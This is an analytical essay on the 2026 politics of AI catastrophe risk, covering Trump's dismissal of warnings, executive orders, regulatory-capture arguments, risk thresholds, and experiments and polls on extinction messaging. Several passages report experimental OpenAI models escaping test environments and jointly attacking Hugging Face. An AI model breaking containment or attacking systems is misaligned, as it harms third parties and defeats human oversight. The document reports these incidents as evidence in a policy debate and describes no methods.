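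On 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force", which he likened to the Space Force, the military branch that Congress created in his first term. He also promised to appoint an AI czar. ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the force would do and that a new armed branch would need an act of Congress. Trump wrote that the government could look for "BAD" using existing criminal and civil law. According to RTVI, he also wanted the force to protect the industry from attempts to destroy it.

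### A frame made of older warnings

Calling a warning a hoax is also a comparison. People who liken AI to nuclear weapons choose a danger that their listeners already accept as real, while Trump invited his supporters to treat the warning about AI like others they already distrust. Supporters who accept his comparison can reach a conclusion without learning anything about AI.

The posts contain all four elements of Entman's definition of framing. The problem they describe is the campaign against AI, and the cause is "Revolutionaries" who work for somebody else. The moral judgement is that these people are traitors, and the remedy is to keep building and trust the president. The posts barely mention what AI systems can do.

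A RedState columnist quickly extended the pattern to doomsayers on any issue, who he said "are generally wrong". But he also conceded that climate change was "not entirely a hoax". He is only one sympathetic writer, so his column is weak evidence of how other supporters reacted.

Trump also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and it is odd to think that a technology will decide which country dominates the world but could not do the world much harm. He can reconcile these views by saying that AI is powerful but always does what its owners want, so the only danger is bad owners. His government's policies come close to that position.

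### What his administration did about AI risk

On 2 June, three months before the posts, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create compulsory licences. The export controls on Anthropic's models, which were compulsory, followed ten days later. A government centre also tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers before release, under agreements that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes.

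Fifteen days after the hoax posts, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the accord's four commitments: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. The controls cover hacking and biological and chemical threats. They are also meant to stop models from gaining "unintended access to technical systems", a milder version of the fear that Trump had called a hoax.

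On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is a group of senior officials with 120 days to write a report, not a new armed branch. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says that the group will study threats to biosecurity and the water supply, and that its reported charter raises the possibility of legally requiring AI laboratories to report security breaches. The name follows an order of 29 September directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term that researchers worried about AI use for the systems they fear most. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), Trump later posted that the White House regarded anyone who kept using the old term as "THE ENEMY".

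The administration accepts a direct link between AI and cyber or biological attacks, but Trump rejects the idea that AI is a danger on the scale of nuclear weapons or pandemics. Many careful people hold both views. The distinction between people misusing AI and AI taking over became harder to defend in the summer, when OpenAI reported that experimental models had broken out of their test environments and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a website that stores code.

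### Who gains from fear

Critics of the AI companies have long suspected that executives talk about catastrophe because it benefits their companies financially. One version of the charge is that they seek regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Strict rules cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on audits, security and lawyers, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half.

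Another criticism is that alarm about AI helps companies sell it. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) describe "AI Panic Marketing", in which a company claims its product is almost godlike, then points to how much it is spending to tame it. They separately criticize campaigners for relying heavily on a few rich donors. One of these, Open Philanthropy, put nearly half a billion dollars into training people to work on the dangers of AI.

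The accusations are hard to reconcile. If alarm leads to strict rules that crush small rivals, it cannot also be a way of avoiding regulation, as a 2023 editorial in *Nature* suggested it was. Trump took a third position, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but executives who ask for such rules are probably worried.

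Yoshua Bengio replies to the charge of regulatory capture that a slowdown would cost the leading companies money. AFP reported that the alarm of mid-September sent stocks falling, which seems to support him. This is a good answer to the claim that fear is a sales technique, but it is less convincing about a slowdown that binds every company. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but if all of them slow down together, each keeps its place and saves money on the next training run, and newcomers may find it harder to catch up. Crowell & Moring note that the six companies in the accord promised to "meet regularly to establish standards", and that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow development.

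What companies lobbied for is better evidence than what their motives might be:

- The draft of the June order allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump put off signing a broader version on 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives, as Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported.
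- OpenAI published a plan for federal rules in June that included tests for severe risks, outside audits and a condition on government purchases. An analyst in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that these requirements depend on earlier steps which the plan leaves out.
- Anthropic circulated a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Under this bill, The Next Web reported, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic promised to rewrite. Safety campaigners called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

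OpenAI's audits might burden smaller firms, depending on which models they covered. Otherwise, the companies have mostly asked for lighter rules, which doesn't fit well with the theory that they spread alarm to bring in heavy ones. Regulatory capture through access to officials looks more likely. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about rules for frontier models, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. Publishing the rules and exempting small developers whose models pose little danger would remedy this.

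The fact that some people gain from fear of AI has little bearing on whether it is dangerous, since locksmiths also gain from fear of burglary, which is a real threat. People who dismiss the danger can have money at stake too. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Trump's 2026 financial disclosures show millions of dollars in purchases of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects.

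### How much evidence a warning needs

A stronger objection is that nobody has shown that AI could cause human extinction, so the idea should not direct policy. In May 2023 the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) complained of "sci-fi" presented as science, and asked for attention to present problems. After the extinction statement came out later that month, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the signatories believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once, and that if they didn't, it was unclear why the threat was as urgent as a continuing pandemic and a war involving a nuclear power.

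The *Nature* editorial, published that June, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called stories about existential risk "fearmongering". In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price accused the journal of forgetting an elementary rule of safety: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

His rule is easy to write down. If *p* is the chance of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause and *C* the cost of investigating it, an investigation is worthwhile when

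*p × L > C*, or equivalently *p > C / L*

If a serious research programme costs $1 billion and a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the bar is about one in eight million. Price gets a similar figure from aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He treats this as a rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could cause human extinction. The comparison is very crude because people take flights one at a time and it isn't clear what would count as one "flight" of AI.

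Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the rubber O-rings sealing its boosters might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while its engineers thought the real chance was about one in 100.

Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. He replies that risk managers often have to rely on experts' rough judgements. The second is "Pascal's mugging", named after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. By the same reasoning, anyone could block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are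 far from tiny. The 2023 survey of AI researchers supports him, though its numbers are opinions rather than measurements.

Price is right about the editorial. A journal cannot sensibly tell people to stop discussing a danger that many leading scientists in the field take seriously. But his rule justifies investigation and does not show that any particular restriction is wise. A restriction that costs *K* and changes the chance of disaster from *p₀* to *p₁* is worthwhile only when

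*(p₀ − p₁) × L > K*

With eight billion lives at stake, lowering the chance of losing them by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 80,000 lives on average, and raising it by the same amount would lose as many. A ban on publishing model weights could keep a dangerous tool from terrorists, but it could also deprive defenders of that tool and leave too much power with a few companies. If nobody knows which effect is larger, an enormous *L* does not help decide whether to adopt the ban.

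In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a risk speculative when the true risk may turn out to be zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They think catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system does immense damage by acting against its makers' intentions, is speculative in the same way. The example also supports Price, because astronomers kept measuring. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probabilities of AI doom, which aren't based on anything like an insurer's records, and make gathering evidence a main goal of policy.

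The incidents of 2026 provide some of that evidence. Before *Challenger* exploded, engineers had found scorched O-rings on earlier flights that landed safely. Critics in 2023 could fairly say that AI had nothing comparable. The attack on Hugging Face and the other escapes from test environments now come close, since each was a failure of containment that did limited damage. These incidents make it hard to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, but they fell far short of extinction.

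### Whether past alarms are a fair sample

RedState's columnist relied on the respectable argument that people have often panicked about new technology and usually been wrong. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. The US Senate held hearings, and publishers began to censor themselves. Later research found that Wertham had altered his evidence.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues define a *technopanic* as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology or medium. They accept that AI can pose real threats, but object to writers who use religious language and *Terminator* references, demand sweeping controls and ignore the drawbacks of those controls. They also explain why the press repeats such claims. An editor at The Guardian found that the newspaper's worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its best-case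 ones. American state legislatures had considered over 90 AI bills by the middle of 2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024, though these bills cover many issues besides extinction.

They also draw on interviews with people who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Most interviewees did not expect an apocalypse, and one had not read the whole letter. This is a reason for caution in treating signatures as a measure of what signatories believe, although the interviews concern the longer letter and not the one-sentence statement on extinction.

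Past technopanics are a poor sample of warnings because the word "panic" implies that the alarm was excessive, so a list of them will leave out the warnings that came true. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and others warned that lead in petrol would poison the public. Manufacturers sold leaded petrol for most of the century anyway, and it damaged the health of millions. Other warnings look foolish only because people acted on them. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the disaster scientists had predicted did not happen. A fair test would need a list of warnings that somebody drew up before knowing how they turned out.

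Even a perfect record of false alarms would prove less than it seems to. If each alarm has a chance *p* of being true, the chance that *n* independent alarms all turn out false is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians use this to set a rough upper limit on *p*, known as the rule of three:

*p < 3 / n*, with 95 per cent confidence

Thirty false alarms are therefore compatible with a 10 per cent chance that the next alarm is real. Lowering that figure to Price's one in ten million would take thirty million false alarms. The record is short, and for extinction it is also biased, because nobody could have survived a true alarm to record it.

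The warnings about AI also differ from most earlier ones in that some come from the people who make it. Comic-book publishers, for example, did not warn parents about comics. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues observe that Mark Zuckerberg's critics never accused Facebook of wiping out humanity, and that he never warned of it himself. They take this as a sign of how extreme the AI panic is. But a warning from the people who make a product deserves more attention than one from outsiders.

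### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a better argument than critics who point to past panics, because they explain why AI should be manageable. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly and test it on unimportant jobs before trusting it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never get control of a factory. People therefore have many chances to notice a problem before it becomes a catastrophe.

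Some critics consider nuclear weapons the wrong comparison except for military AI, which they set aside. When discussing accidents, they prefer to compare AI with nuclear power. They argue that countries raced to build warheads but not unsafe reactors, because a country that neglects reactor safety mostly harms itself. This point about incentives is good, but fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe, and software can cross borders more easily than fallout.

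Critics dispute nearly every step of their argument. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve. A forum post, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that the essay's predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion are already out of date. Its author nonetheless thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth on whether AI will transform the labour market by 2035.

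The 2026 incidents expose a more specific weakness in the essay, which relies on safeguards that work when an organisation adopts AI. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, and nobody had adopted them. Companies also use their newest models to help develop the next ones, and they can do this before hospitals or banks change how they work.

The essay's argument about misuse is stronger. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't reveal whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training a model to refuse will either block honest users or let criminals through. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put more effort into what they call resilience, such as filtering email, repairing software and screening orders for DNA. Their May 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, sets out the drawbacks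 of emergency measures. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with them, lists three: such measures restrict people because of harms that have not happened, burden people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. The export controls introduced a month later had all three faults.

Parts of Trump's June order follow the same approach. It sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. These measures are useful whether or not AI threatens humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that other choices are harder. Making powerful models widely available strengthens defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could release something uncontrollable if it is not.

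## What experiments show about public concern

In 2023, *Nature* urged its readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday, partly because of how such talk affects public attention. The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. People who issue the warnings usually hope that alarm will make the public demand action. A few researchers have tested these ideas by showing people different messages and comparing their answers.

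### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They showed randomly chosen groups different messages so that they could attribute differences in the groups' answers to the messages. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

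Hoes and Gilardi had three groups each read five headlines with a few lines of opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They realised that this "capability" question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how much it would matter. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened, and in June they asked all three questions.

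Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, publicly recording them before collecting the data so that they could not pick out the most striking results afterwards. Researchers usually take a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. At that threshold, three or four of the 69 hypotheses would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi therefore also reported adjusted p-values, which allow for the number of tests.

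The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read the existential headlines, with the adjusted p-value in brackets.

| What participants rated | Scale | February (US) | May (UK and US) | June (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
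| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The existential headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 of every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing.

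If the distraction hypothesis were right, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven changes are rises, though only the February one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The exception, a drop of 0.42 in May, is the largest change in the table and gives the hypothesis some support, though it narrowly misses statistical significance. But ratings rose slightly in the June experiment, which used the same question with more people, so the May drop was probably chance. Half of the May participants were British and none of the June ones were, so a distraction effect confined to Britain remains possible.

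In June, participants rated AI as much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as much more likely. Reading about extinction did not change that order. They also gave both kinds of harm similar ratings for impact, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction and immediate harms include biased software. Many people probably rate lesser harms so high on a ten-point scale that they have little room to rate extinction higher.

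### What a single exposure cannot show

Participants in these experiments answered soon after reading five headlines. Someone who follows the news may see warnings about AI every week for years, along with replies dismissing them. A single session cannot show whether the effect of one reading fades by the next day or builds up with repetition. By 2024, many participants had probably already heard that AI might wipe out humanity. The headlines may only have reminded them, in which case hearing the idea for the first time could have a larger effect.

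February's rise in concern about immediate harm is harder to interpret because the control group read nothing. Extinction headlines may have made people more alert to bias and misinformation, or reading anything alarming about AI may have made them gloomier.

A more basic difficulty is that the critics mostly worry about how limited attention is divided. A survey participant can rate both kinds of harm at 9 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon or an editor with one front page has to choose a subject. Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that fear of extinction does not displace people's other worries, but survey ratings can't show whether it displaces other subjects on the agenda of a legislature or a research funder.

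### Testing which messages move people to act

Public concern about an issue does little to change policy if the issue has low *salience*, meaning that people think other issues are more important. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have failed to raise the salience of AI, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

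An experiment on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

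Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form a message's score is

*score = (times picked as most likely − times picked as least likely) / times shown*

If people saw a message 1,000 times and picked it as most likely 350 times and least likely 150 times, it would score 0.2. If everyone picked at random, every message would score about zero. This method improves on ordinary ratings because participants cannot call everything important.

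Jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk ranked last overall. The paper's abstract overstates this result by putting existential risk last "across all demographics". It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

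Trippenbach and colleagues think jobs came first because inflation and high living costs make losing a job feel like an immediate, personal danger. The three messages about children scored about equally well and worked for supporters of both parties. In focus groups, participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots.

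Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the individual scores are unlikely to be flukes. The ranking of themes is less reliable because each theme's average depends on only three messages. One mental-health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", scored so low that it pulled down the theme's average, while the other two averaged about zero. Three different messages about extinction might have scored higher or lower.

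MaxDiff also measures only relative strength, so some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. Nor did the test measure whether people would act on their concern, such as by signing a petition or calling a politician. The focus groups suggest that this matters especially for the winning theme, since participants who worried about their jobs rarely thought of it as a political problem and believed it was up to them to retrain.

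The authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise awareness of AI risk. They want the public to press for AI regulation, and their survey of five countries in June 2025 had already led them to recommend jobs and relationships as themes. This is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test. But they also believe that AI could cause human extinction and acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved people like themselves, so they had no obvious motive to find that such warnings fail with everybody else.

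### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings don't lead to action.

One reason warnings of human extinction might not hold people's attention is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs, so they may dismiss the message that reminded them. If so, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention but quickly lose it.

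People also underestimate exponential growth, as they did in the early weeks of COVID-19. The idea that AI systems could improve themselves faster and faster sounds far-fetched to someone who expects next year to look much like this one.

Finally, people engage more with information they can connect to their own lives. Parents can imagine losing a child, but nobody has experienced a machine taking over the world. Films such as *The Terminator* depict this, but Trippenbach and colleagues think they make the danger seem like fantasy.

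All three are well-known findings from other subjects, and the paper acknowledges having no direct experimental evidence that they apply to warnings about AI. The first fits badly with the headline experiments, in which headlines about extinction made people slightly more worried. If people reject messages that remind them of death, those headlines should have had no effect or made people less worried. The lack of personal reference fits better, because it would explain how people can believe in a danger without acting on it.

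### The Day After

Trippenbach and colleagues raise an obvious objection to all this, which is that the campaign against nuclear weapons also warned of the death of everybody. In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, to about 100 million people. They credit the film with changing opinion and policy, and they attribute its success to personal reference. Nuclear weapons had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, schoolchildren had seen the pictures, and millions of viewers or their parents had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. People have no comparable AI disaster to remember.

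This is plausible, because the film's victims were farmers and students in the middle of America. But the film cannot have created the movement, because about a million people had demonstrated against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, 17 months before the broadcast. Its best-documented effect was on President Ronald Reagan, who saw it before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He later negotiated the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, though he had many other reasons to do so.

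The people who demonstrated in 1982 also had something definite to ask for, which was a freeze on building more weapons.

### Fear and something to do about it

Psychologists have studied since the 1950s whether frightening people changes what they do. In a 1965 experiment by Leventhal, Singer and Jones, students at Yale University read booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The more frightening booklets made students more worried and more in favour of vaccination. But only about 3 per cent of students who read a booklet without specific instructions went for the injection. About 28 per cent went among students who also got a suggestion to plan a time to go and a map showing the health centre, although they already knew where it was.

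Kim Witte built this into a theory in 1992. In her theory, people who see a serious threat consider whether anything would work against it and whether they could do it themselves. They try to reduce the danger if they think both are true, and otherwise try to reduce their fear by denying the threat or not thinking about it.

In a 2015 review in *Psychological Bulletin*, Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes and behaviour on average, and they worked better when they also described something people could do. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired. Many of the messages were about deadly diseases, so the review is further evidence against the idea that people simply shut out reminders of death.

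Most of this research concerns things a person can do alone, such as getting vaccinated, but no one can stop the development of dangerous AI alone. Nikola Jurkovic's advice to keep two weeks of food and water at home gives frightened readers something to do, but it protects their household without making AI less dangerous. The closest equivalent to the Yale map would be a particular bill, with the name and phone number of the politician who is undecided about it.

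### The missing experiment

If the main problem is that people have nothing in their own experience to relate AI to, comparing it with nuclear weapons or a pandemic might help. Most adults remember COVID-19, and nearly everyone has seen a picture of a mushroom cloud.

It is unknown whether comparing AI to nuclear weapons or pandemics affects public concern. A brief search found no experiment that varies the comparison itself. Such an experiment would be easy to run. One group would read that AI could cause human extinction, a second would read the same claim with a comparison to nuclear war, and a third would read it with a comparison to a pandemic. Hoes and Gilardi varied which dangers people read about, not whether AI was compared to nuclear war or a pandemic. The middling score for weapons of mass destruction in the message test does not answer the question either, since a message can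 mention such weapons without comparing AI to them.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, reports the most closely related experiment. In a nationally representative American survey, some people read about AI as a "Pandora's box" and others read about it as "social progress". Those who read about progress supported AI more. Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, had no effect by themselves but did in combination with the text. Pandora's box resembles Warren Buffett's metaphor of the genie in its bottle, so this is some evidence that metaphors of irreversibility affect opinion. However, the difference between the two groups does not by itself show whether the Pandora's box text reduced support for AI or the progress text increased it.

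Older surveys show that people took familiar dangers more seriously than AI. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* tabulates a survey, from a report published in January 2019, in which Americans rated 15 global risks. On average, they put the chance of harmful consequences at 45 per cent for AI, 49 per cent for weapons of mass destruction and 50 per cent for the spread of infectious diseases. The gap was larger for expected damage, where weapons of mass destruction ranked first and AI second from last. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also concluded from polling that the public was much less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate.

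The comparison could therefore lead people to take AI more seriously, but it could also make AI seem less worrying than nuclear weapons or pandemics.

### Agreement with the 2023 statement

Several pollsters have asked people whether they agree with the exact wording of the May 2023 extinction statement. Days after it appeared, Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,407 American adults and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. In July 2023, YouGov put the statement to 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants AI development to slow down, and 70 per cent agreed. In a 2024 survey by the Harvard Undergraduate Association, about 40 per cent of 273 students agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the last two results.

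The Harvard students may have been more sceptical because they were young. In the Rethink Priorities survey, people aged 18 to 24 were also the least likely to agree. But a sample of 273 students at one university is weak evidence about young people in general.

People who agreed with the statement did not necessarily worry about AI in daily life. In the same survey, 68 per cent of Americans said they worried at most a little in daily life about the effects of AI, compared with 71 per cent in April, before the statement. Half put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15 per cent or more, though the most common answer was about 1 per cent. The percentages are probably not carefully considered forecasts, since people who really believed the chance was 15 per cent or more would likely worry more than a little.

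Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common objection among people who disagreed with the statement was that other problems mattered more. About 23 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Many thought other threats were more imminent. The statement is open to that objection because it names two other threats, pandemics and nuclear war.

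### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after the event.

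Kestin and Soares asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and the median only had to move up one range. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

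Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and the other eight did not change. Agreement with the 2023 statement rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 per cent.

The audience was not much like the public, since 93 per cent already agreed before the talk. Its members had chosen to attend an evening about a book with that title, and people who avoid thinking about death presumably did not come. The study had no comparison group. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. The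 study does suggest that an hour of argument can shift interested newcomers, which is more than five headlines did, but it can't show whether the change lasted a month or led them to act.

### Warnings and incidents

A real incident may be more persuasive than an expert's warning. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. Groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. In July, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

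By August, the details of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models had come out. Engagious replaced the three executives in its message with a simple account of the attack, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and the later part of the message, about future catastrophes, no longer struck them as fearmongering. Several brought up *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the new script had already mentioned science fiction.

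These were focus groups, not a randomised experiment. Different people took part in different weeks, and the August script changed in other ways, such as replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Still, the result fits what Trippenbach and colleagues say about personal reference, except that the example that worked was about AI escaping control rather than jobs or children. This suggests their advice may be too pessimistic about catastrophe as a subject. People may be willing to listen once there is an actual event to describe.

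### What changed in autumn 2026

In September 2026 researchers resigned publicly, the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, and Bill Gates talked about a billion deaths. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed news of the calls for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

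Three polls each asked a question about extinction that was easier to say yes to than the one before, so their rising figures may overstate how much fear of extinction grew. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found in early June that 27 per cent of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a mid-September Politico poll in which 63 per cent of adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found by the end of that month that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could still call it a moderate risk, and someone who thinks the risk is small could still be somewhat concerned.

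Polls that repeat the same question show smaller changes:

- The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Two samples of about 1,300 people can easily differ by that much by chance.
- The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 per cent in late September, which Quinnipiac University Poll calls little changed since March.
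- Among liberals, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent.

The rise among liberals is large, but much of it may have happened before September. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) tracks a more general question, whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, the year ChatGPT suddenly became famous and the extinction statement was published. It was still 52 per cent in June 2026, although over those three years it had risen by ten points among Democrats and fallen by ten among Republicans. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, however,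 reports that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by seven points in the two years to December 2025, to 63 per cent.

The autumn also provided a rough test of the distraction hypothesis outside a laboratory, and fear of extinction had not crowded out other worries. After weeks of headlines about extinction, about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, more people worried about humans misusing AI (52 per cent) than about AI acting on its own (33 per cent).

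### From concern to votes

The June poll shows that voters can fear AI without treating it as a priority. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Of those who thought extinction from AI likely, more than nine in ten did not name it, and this group made up a quarter of all voters. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks that a danger stays theoretical until people see it affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly.

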